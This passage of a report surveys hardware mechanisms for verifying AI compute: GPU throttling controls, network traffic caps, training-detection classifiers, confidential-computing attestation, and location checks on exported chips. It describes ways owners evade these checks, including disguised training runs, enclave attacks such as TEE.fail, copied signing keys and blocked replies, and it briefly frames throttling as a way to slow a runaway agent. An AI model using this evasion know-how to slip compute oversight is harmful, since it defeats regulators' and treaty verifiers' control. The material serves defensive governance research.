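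The Princeton team tested this in AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU one clock cycle at a time. They modelled Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and ran calculations with the same dimensions as those in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and uses each piece of data many times. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for memory. The team compared ten possible controls and chose four. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share, and the fourth acts on the smaller memory inside each core. The table gives the loss of speed when a control cuts the available resource to one-eighth or, for the control that adds delay, when it raises the waiting time eightfold.

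| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less usable L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Added delay in the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not clear from the measure used |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to core memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

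An authority could therefore slow one phase while barely affecting the other. Each control's effect depends on how many tokens the chip handles together. As the number rose from 128 to 4,096, the added delay lost its effect and the other three controls began to slow the chip, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. A chip that serves many users at once could be near that crossover, so the authority might need several controls together. Most pairs of controls slowed the chip less than expected from their separate effects, because the tighter bottleneck hid the other.

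The controls generally slowed six scientific, graphics and data-conversion programs much less than they slowed the language models. The exception was a program that also relies heavily on core memory. Switching off some of the cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

Even 10,680 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, would need fewer than a million transistors. The 10,000 blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch would need up to 400 million, but those blocks also check signed licences, and the Princeton figures don't include the circuit that would decide when to slow the chip.

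The controls act quickly, since 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake. Shrinking the cache takes longest to have its full effect because the chip can keep using data in the closed part until other data replaces it.

Ma and Forzani leave open who or what would trigger the slowdown. A detector on the chip could trigger it on recognising dangerous behaviour by the model, but this would require better methods for interpreting models. A trusted authority could also send a signed command. Since the owner could block that command, a designer might instead make the slow speed the default, as the RAND scheme does for unlicensed chips.

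Even then, an 80 per cent cut would only stretch a three-month job to 15 months. That might give people time to deal with a runaway agent, but it wouldn't enforce a ban on large training runs.

The simulation covers only inference on one chip. Training also involves calculating how to change the weights and exchanging results with other chips, so the same controls could affect it differently. Ma and Forzani expect the general pattern to hold on newer GPUs, although the strength of each control may change. They also argue that software could recover little of the lost speed, because the programs they used already adapt to the hardware. Nobody has tested this by writing programs specifically for a slowed chip. The design also assumes that an owner with physical access can't alter the chip's circuits, which a simulation can't test.

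### Capping the traffic between machines

A limit on network traffic could obstruct the exchange of gradients in training without affecting inference, because copies of a finished model can answer requests without communicating with each other. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients total about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each machine must send and receive a total of about 270 gigabytes a second. A machine with 72 GPUs that generates 10,000 tokens per GPU each second needs only 1.4 megabytes a second for the text.

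Researchers in a project supervised by MIRI's technical governance team tested the idea on two machines, each with two A100s, connected by an ordinary Ethernet link. They used monitoring software to record the traffic on the link and proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training designed to communicate less | Bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
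| Image generation | Up to about 0.7 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 0.01 MB/s on average |

All the training runs exceeded the limit, while text, image and video generation stayed below it. But image generation came close at only one request every two seconds, so a busier service would probably need a higher limit.

Loading a model onto the machines also exceeds the limit. Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the test, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading it at 1 megabyte a second would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts or loading models through a server the verifier trusts. That server could also check that the model is permitted.

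The low-communication test used DiLoCo, a published training method in which machines work separately for many steps before they combine their results. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the run. A hard cap of 1 megabyte a second would have delayed the run without making it impractical. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transmit, compared with almost four months for 10 terabytes.

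Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their prototype is trivial to deceive, because the monitoring software runs on the owner's machines. They also tested only methods that update all the model's weights. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and some forms of fine-tuning change only a small fraction of the weights, so either might need much less traffic between machines. A limit on that traffic also does not affect training that fits on a single machine.

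The prototype's developers estimate that it would take a couple of person-weeks to deploy. They report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a version that uses programmable network cards to limit each compute tray's bandwidth. Such a card could enforce the limit independently of the host machine's software, though an owner could still try to tamper with the card or add another connection.

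### Recognising training from built-in counters

Cloud companies already collect data on power, network traffic and processor use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. That result applies to cooperative customers, and Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested what happens when customers disguise their work.

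Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, and used the readings to train a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a job is training. The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate across all the runs, including disguised training, and at least 99.4 per cent accurate on GPU models that were not in its training data.

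Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. Training runs the model forward, as inference does, and then uses about twice that computation again to calculate the changes to the weights.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. To test it against unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training and measured its accuracy on that family. Accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent including attacks designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. On those attacks alone, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

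Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. This supports Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that verifiers keep usage logs and recheck them later with improved software. A cheat might evade detection at first and be caught a year later. That could be enough to deter a company but not to stop a state from finishing a dangerous model.

Training across several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, because communication between chips leaves additional traces in the readings. The classifier identified at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised multi-GPU training, even when it had no examples of that disguise. This is encouraging for efforts to limit large training runs, but the largest machine in the test had eight GPUs, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000.

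False alarms could be a problem in large data centres. The classifier wrongly labelled 3.1 per cent of non-training workloads as training. In a data centre with 16,000 chips all serving customers, the same rate would produce about 490 false alarms every 30 seconds. Averaging over longer periods would remove random errors, but not errors caused by a harmless workload that consistently resembles training. The classifier's threshold is adjustable, so a regulator could accept more false alarms to miss less training, while a cloud company could choose the opposite.

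Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a plan to use physical sensors in a follow-up project, because an owner could falsify the counters.

### Measuring power at the cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a physical sensor on one Nvidia H200 that Amodo hosts. They put a coil around the GPU's power cables to detect changes in the current from the magnetic field it produced, and recorded the signal ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

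The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's weights, because that step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and the classifier did almost as well when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256. A real monitoring system could therefore use much slower, and probably cheaper, recording equipment.

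Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested whether it recognised the one left out. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the fourth disguise's drop in power raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. Because they added the rule to catch this disguise, its success is weaker evidence about untried ones.

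Each training recording in the study lasted five seconds and contained at least one complete weight update, but updates in a very large run may be further apart than that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a ten-second step for DeepSeek-R1, in which case a recording started at random could miss the update. Longer recordings would reduce this problem, but researchers still need to test them on large models. The models in this study had at most 21 billion parameters, and all the recordings came from the same GPU.

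Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* attempts this measurement with a prototype that uses power and utilisation readings from a small computer intended for devices such as robots. *Flop around and find out LLM training workload size* extends the method to a machine with two V100 GPUs. It adds the amount of data sent over NVLink and tests the estimator on workloads designed to mislead it.

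Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in their A100 measurements that an owner can change how much energy each operation takes, and these estimators have to deal with that problem. Adding network data could help, because an owner would have to falsify two kinds of evidence consistently. But the V100 dates from 2017, and two V100s connected by NVLink are far simpler than a modern rack.

### Timing a chip's answers

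A verifier could give a chip a task and time the answer instead of trusting the chip's readings. Monfared and colleagues tested several such tasks on Nvidia T4 and H100 GPUs. In one group of tests, the chip solved mathematical puzzles while also running a language model. It took longer than an idle chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The puzzles used different parts of the chip, so comparing the delays could show which kind of circuit the hidden work was using.

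Constant puzzles consume power and slow down legitimate work. The researchers therefore also tested an occasional check on the H100's memory:

1. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the memory with random data.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip has to compute a hash from that number and many scattered pieces of the stored data.
4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

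If the owner has moved the data to the host machine's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection. In the tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters, it didn't fit beside the stored data, and the longer response time revealed that the data had been moved.

The memory check used little power and hardly slowed the permitted model, but it occupied most of the chip's memory, which is typically 80 gigabytes. It therefore seems better suited to showing that a chip is idle, or running only a small model, than to monitoring a chip in full use.

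An owner could also have another GPU of the same model answer the challenge, which Monfared and colleagues consider acceptable for their purposes but a treaty inspector might not. Challenging every declared chip at the same moment would make it harder for the owner to substitute one for another, but the owner could still use an undeclared chip. The study also sets no cut-off between an honest and a suspicious response time, and reports no rates for false alarms or missed violations.

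### Lucid Computing's testbed

In the tests of disguised workloads, the researchers attacked their own classifiers. Lucid Computing, a startup, plans to separate the roles of builder and attacker. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, with two servers that each contain eight H100s and run the institute's ordinary work. Lucid will build and repair the system, and the institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. They agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

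Lucid wants the system to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. A Datacenter Secure Control Module with a reprogrammable chip starts before the host machine, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. A programmable network card records and restricts traffic without keeping its contents. The CPUs and GPUs attest to the software and the model. Another computer inside the cluster compares this evidence with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt.

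Lucid's design splits the work of a guarantee processor among several devices, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one of them. The institute's team will try to falsify attestations and power readings, send traffic through hidden channels, and tamper with the hardware.

Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. That would be accurate enough to expose a large false declaration, but it could still miss a dangerous run in a large data centre. With 100,000 H100s, a 10 per cent error is equivalent to the work of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months at their peak rate for 8-bit numbers. The verifier would need other evidence, such as network records, to rule out hidden work within the margin of error.

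Other targets are to detect unauthorised movement of the GPUs, detect traffic above an agreed limit, and fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the open letter of July 2026, describes the testbed as already operating. Lucid and Amodo have so far described its design and aims, but not the outcome of any attack.

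Lucid acknowledges that sixteen GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster uses and that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000. Someone must install and inspect each additional device on the data path. The system also can't detect chips that the owner hasn't declared, even if it withstands every attack on the ones it monitors.

### Prototypes still in development

Amodo is building a pilot system that records network traffic and re-runs some of the work to check it. It is combining network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for verifying inference, using a rack of H200s. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and methods for proving that memory has been erased. Cankaya and colleagues simulated a gateway in software, and Amodo's pilot would bring some of the ideas in that gateway closer to a test on real AI hardware.

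Oxford's new Hardware AI Governance Lab is at an earlier stage. The lab, part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, brings together chip designers and governance researchers, including Petrie and Cankaya. It expects to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and hopes to support proof-of-concept systems later.

Nobody has published a test of a complete flexHEG on a frontier workload. Such a test would put a guarantee processor and a working accelerator inside a secure enclosure, then change the rules during a large training run. The existing experiments mostly test whether an observer can recognise a workload. They don't show whether a guarantee processor can keep up with the traffic, stop a forbidden job and survive physical attack at the same time. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of governance hardware that counts operations on the chip.

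A small-scale test could answer some of these questions without a new accelerator. Engineers could put a programmable network card and its accelerator in a tamper-evident enclosure, have the card enforce a traffic limit, and let an independent team try to bypass it. They could then repeat the test on a full rack, where heat, repairs and thousands of connections would make the system much harder to secure. Even a successful rack test would not show whether a state with years to prepare could secretly defeat the system.

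## What confidential computing on today's AI chips can prove

Nobody sells a flexHEG yet, but Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its accelerators since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia designed it to protect customers' data from cloud providers, but a regulator or treaty partner could also use the signed evidence it produces about the software on a machine.

### Setting up the protected area

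A GPU can't do this alone. It needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key the operator doesn't have. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process from Nvidia's side. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it from the outside by intercepting messages between the software and an H100 (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). In outline:

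1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU starts its security processors one after another. Each runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The GPU blocks the host machine from most of its memory and nearly all of its control registers.
4. The CPU starts the virtual machine. Nvidia's driver inside it and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a method that keeps the secret from anyone listening in. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
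5. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. It derives the signing key partly from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip and partly from measurements of the firmware.
6. The verifier checks that a chain of certificates connects the signing key to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with Nvidia's approved values.
7. If everything matches, the user can allow programs to run on the GPU.

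The CPU signs a separate statement about the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, so a full check needs both statements.

To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it inside the protected memory. Both sides count messages, so the operator can't replay an old one. The data in the HBM is unencrypted, as Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge*, and only the GPU's access controls keep the host out.

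### What the verifier learns

Suppose a developer attests a server just before a training job. The verifier then knows that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware in confidential mode, and that the virtual machine started with software that has a particular hash. If the developer also supplies source code that compiles to the same hash, the verifier can read the code to learn what the software was written to do.

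Attestation doesn't show what the server did at other times, or which data the program used unless the program records it. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. The owner could finish the attested job, turn confidential mode off, run something else and attest the server again the next day.

Attestation can prove that a particular job ran, but its biggest gap is that it can't prove the owner didn't run a forbidden job on other machines. Ten Vera Rubin racks that never attest to anything could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 46 days at their peak rate, and Nvidia ships 1,000 Vera Rubin racks every month.

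Confidential mode also hides information that other checks would use. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode because the counters could reveal what a customer is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a NIC still can't read the GPU's memory directly in this mode, so a guarantee processor on the NIC would probably need an exception from Nvidia.

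### From attestation to a training record

EQTY Lab's signed records extend the evidence beyond the start of a job to the job itself. Morrison's talk on behalf of the company, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, describes certificates that also show where a job ran and who ran it.

When a developer fine-tunes a model, the certificate could contain hashes of the original weights, the new data, the training code and the finished weights. If the developer trains the model further, the next certificate begins with the hash of those finished weights. An auditor can use the hashes to trace a released model back to its origins without seeing the weights or the data.

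EQTY Lab demonstrated this with MindEye 2, a medical-imaging model. The company verified the model's benchmark results without repeating the work, and the record showed that the computing took place on Intel and Nvidia chips in North Carolina. Morrison says the method takes up 10 per cent of the computing, which is the company's own figure.

Checking such a certificate takes much less computing than replaying the training run, but the auditor has to trust the hardware that signed it. Someone still has to inspect the datasets behind the hashes, and the developer determines how complete the chain is. If the original weights came from a machine that issued no certificates, the record omits the computing used to produce them. A regulator could close this gap by accepting only chains that go back to random starting weights.

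A certificate could show that a server runs an approved version of a deployed model with its safety filter switched on. Customers' software could check the certificate before sending data. But the developer could still run a second copy without the filter on another server.

### How many chips it covers

Early versions protected one GPU at a time. The protected area can now include a whole rack:

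| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, to save time, but its attestation does cover the four switches between the GPUs. NVLink encryption on Blackwell arrived after the chips. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, users first found that NVLink didn't work in confidential mode with eight GPUs, and one later confirmed that it worked with a newer driver.

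Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin rack as a single security domain, and Nvidia lists the rack as in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that eleven cloud companies, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave, are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

Even a rack is small compared with a large training run. The 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3 would fill 2,000 eight-GPU servers or 223 Vera Rubin racks. Each server or rack would attest separately, and the verifier would have to determine which ones had worked on the same model.

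### The measured slowdown

Nvidia's own test, with losses of up to 7.5 per cent, covered only inference. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, also tested training. They ran each job on the same B200 server with the protection on and off:

| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference, tuned software, 256-token answers | 8 | 14% |
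| Inference, standard software | 1 | 35–39% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

Confidential computing slows the movement of data and instructions, but not the GPU's arithmetic. Each piece of work that the CPU sends to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and generating one token can involve nearly 200 such pieces. The slowdown in inference therefore depends heavily on the choice of software. In a synthetic test, the delays made each step 2.4 times as long, but bundling the whole step into a single submission cut the increase to 4 per cent.

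Yin and Wang, of the company Phala, found larger losses of 13 to 27 per cent for inference on a B300. Changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. Most of their figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of what causes the losses than of their exact size.

Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. A reply in the forum thread had predicted that Blackwell's encryption hardware would prevent any loss of performance. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting NVLink would take about 3.4 per cent of an H100's computing power. The measured slowdown is much larger, at 10 to 13 per cent, probably because their estimate left out the time chips spend waiting for data. By their standards, owners would accept a slowdown that large only with high-level political backing, but would accept the smaller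 slowdown of well-tuned inference wherever regulation required it.

All these tests used a single server. Training across many servers could be much slower on Blackwell, because data leaving a GPU has to go through the CPU first. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on that path, while Nvidia's ConnectX-8 NIC can carry 100. A newer standard called TDISP would let devices such as NICs exchange data with the protected area directly, but it was not yet available on their system in June 2026.

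### The security record

Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travels between the CPU and an H100. The GPU and its driver encrypt most commands and data but leave some metadata, timing and coordination signals exposed. The operator might be able to use these to infer what the GPU is doing and, in some cases, to interfere with it. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They couldn't assess the route that carries users' own programs and data, because Nvidia keeps its software closed.

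They also tried to read every control register on the GPU from the host. Confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia doesn't publish what these registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them posed a risk.

Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs but adds another gap. Yin and Wang point out that the operator's software sets up the switches that connect the GPUs, and that attestation covers neither this software nor the routes it programs. Every GPU could pass attestation correctly while the operator still has unverified control over how they are connected.

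The GPU's security also depends on the CPU, since the virtual machine holds the keys. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in Intel's or AMD's protected areas, which the manufacturers have to fix with updates. Updates help less against physical attacks, three of which Schneier (2025) discusses in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, required physical access and defeated CPU protections on machines with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD said such attacks were outside their products' threat model. The third, TEE.fail, required brief physical access and control of the operating system. It defeated the latest Intel and AMD protections and, through them, Nvidia's GPU attestation. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD gave the same reply to this attack.

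Nvidia aims to protect against "basic physical attacks" but not sophisticated ones. The TEE.fail attack was cheap and simple, so an attacker can go through the CPU to bypass a protection that the GPU was supposed to provide.

### A regulator and a rival state

Attestation is most useful to a domestic regulator when the developer rents its chips. The cloud company controls the building, so the developer can't tamper with the hardware without the cloud company's help. The regulator could require large customers to use confidential mode and keep certificates. It could then compare the certificates with the cloud company's billing records to check that no rented machines are missing.

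A developer with its own data centre has the physical access that these attacks need. If it copied a signing key, it could produce convincing but false statements about what software the machine had run. If seals and random inspections made this riskier, attestation could still give the regulator good evidence, though not proof.

A rival state could open its own machines unseen and take as long as it liked to tamper with them. Statements from those machines would be weak evidence unless an enclosure or inspectors limited physical access. China would also have to trust Nvidia, an American company, to tell it what American data centres were running, because Nvidia supplies the approved hashes, issues the certificates and runs the service that reports revoked ones.

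Confidential computing on today's AI chips can support a treaty only as one source of evidence among several. That evidence would be stronger alongside checks that don't depend on the same keys, such as network taps or rerunning a sample of the work.

### Attesting a whole data centre

Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* outlines a plan that includes cameras and access controls and extends attestation from individual chips to everything in the building. CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and firmware separately, and a common system would combine their attestations.

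A full list of the machines, with each one attesting continuously, could fill some of the gaps in a single server's statement. The owner could then no longer leave out a few racks or switch them to another job unnoticed. The list would have to include the switches and the software that controls them. It still wouldn't cover a second data centre that the owner had kept secret.

Aarne suggests that a developer could then prove that a model had particular safeguards, or that humans could read its chain of thought, without handing over the weights. AI companies might want the same system to reassure customers or to show regulators that they continuously meet security requirements. Aarne says the obstacles are unfinished research and a lack of standards, since laws and treaties can't require something that nobody has precisely specified.

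### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues offers such a specification for the accelerator. Several of the requirements it sets for protecting model weights would also make attestation more reliable:

| Requirement | Current Nvidia chips |
|---|---|
| An identity built into the hardware, and remote attestation | Available |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Available since Blackwell |
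| The accelerator controls which of its memory the host can reach | Blackwell depends on the CPU's protected area |
| The accelerator checks the signature on every program, not just firmware | Blackwell depends on the CPU's protected area |
| Nobody can combine approved operations to leak data | Missing |
| Tamper protection for the compute cores and memory | Outside the threat model |

An accelerator that met the third and fourth requirements would be much less exposed to attacks on the CPU such as TEE.fail. The fifth requirement is the hardest to design for. A sequence of operations can copy out the weights even though each operation may be harmless by itself, so checking the signature on each one is not enough. The draft suggests having the firmware enforce an approved sequence, as a research design called Ascend-CC does, or merging the operations into larger programs that have been checked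 as a whole. It also calls for continuous attestation with tamper-evident logs, which would close the gap left by attesting only at start-up.

Checking every program's signature could also be used for enforcement as well as attestation. In the draft, the developer decides which code to sign. If a regulator or treaty partner had to sign it too, the accelerator wouldn't run any training program without their approval. Researchers would then need outside permission for every code change, so this would suit finished models better than experiments.

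The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. It warns that companies have to approach chip designers while a new architecture is still being planned, because these features take years to develop and can't be added later.

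## Checking where chips are, and the dispute over backdoors

A regulator could also use the signing keys that Nvidia builds into its chips for attestation to check where a chip is. This check reveals almost nothing about what the chip is used for, but it is the chip-based guarantee closest to becoming law. In December 2026 the US Congress was about to vote on a bill that would require exporters to have a reliable way to detect when an AI chip is in a forbidden country.

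### How many chips go missing

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers. Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such figures are. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but researchers have to guess how much remains hidden. The true total is twice the known one if half of the trade is hidden, and ten times as large if 90 per cent is.

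A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced routes into China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

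The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, can send inspectors, but smugglers have prepared for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers because they had already shipped the real servers to China. The replicas could not have passed a check that required signing a message with the real chips' keys.

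### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification, which CSET calls ping-based, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The regulator converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

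Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, although the chip could be in Malaysia instead of Singapore. More servers narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

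Real replies take longer than the formula suggests because cables don't run in straight lines and every router adds a delay. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply is much stronger evidence of the chip's location than a slow one. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but if the chip is near a border, the server has to be very close to it. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 1.5 milliseconds to prove it was still in Vietnam.

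CSET puts the accuracy of timing-based location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres. GPS is far more precise, but in its 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) prefers timing because it is harder to fake. IAPS also found that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap.

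### Relays, stolen keys and silence

A relay can make an internet user in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, because websites usually receive only the relay's address. It doesn't defeat a timing check, because the signed reply still has to come from the chip and the detour delays it. A faster connection helps a smuggler more, because it can make the chip seem closer than it is. Radio links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would take a reply received 10 milliseconds after the request to mean only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

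A smuggler who had copied a chip's key could defeat the check completely by installing the key on an ordinary computer beside the server. That computer would reply promptly while the chip worked in China. Each chip has its own key, so hiding 10,000 chips would require stealing 10,000 keys, unless one flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation. The GPU should sign the location reply with a key that never leaves it, because the TEE.fail attack got around Nvidia's attestation by breaking the CPU's protections.

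Smugglers can also block the server's messages. The regulator then learns that something is wrong but not where the chip is. Chips also fail to respond when they have broken down, lost their connection or not yet left the warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information about chips in transit or storage. Suppose a regulator tracks two million exported chips, and one in a thousand fails to respond in a given month for innocent reasons. The regulator would then have 2,000 false alarms to investigate every month.

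### What CSET found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged each way of locating chips on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspections passed on all four. Avellar and Grunewald rated similar methods in the same month:

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Intrusion (Avellar and Grunewald) | Passes CSET's four criteria |
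|---|---|---|---|
| Timing the chip's reply | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Sending chips back for inspection | High | Relatively invasive | No |

CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure, while Avellar and Grunewald would pick chips at random and demand them at short notice, which presumably leaves a smuggler little time to bring one back from China. Both would use timing as the routine check and send inspectors where the results looked suspicious. BIS doesn't have the resources to inspect everything. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to be enough.

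CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. That is a good reason to prefer timing to inspections, but it doesn't show whether timing is worth its cost, which CSET calls "feasible but non-trivial". CSET expects timing to give investigators leads and to make smugglers spend more, because they would have to defeat the check. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling that expense would deter. CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement but has serious shortcomings that policymakers have mostly overlooked.

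A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. CSET's analysis is better evidence on feasibility, but it agrees that location doesn't identify the user. The Commerce Department tried to address this separately in November 2026 with rules on remote access, which also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

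To make use of a chip's location, a regulator also has to know where the chip is supposed to be. CSET therefore wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even after several resales. CSET would let companies choose their own verification method at first and have BIS decide later whether to mandate one. A third party certified by BIS would run the timing servers, because chip sellers have a conflict of interest in reporting their own customers.

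### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

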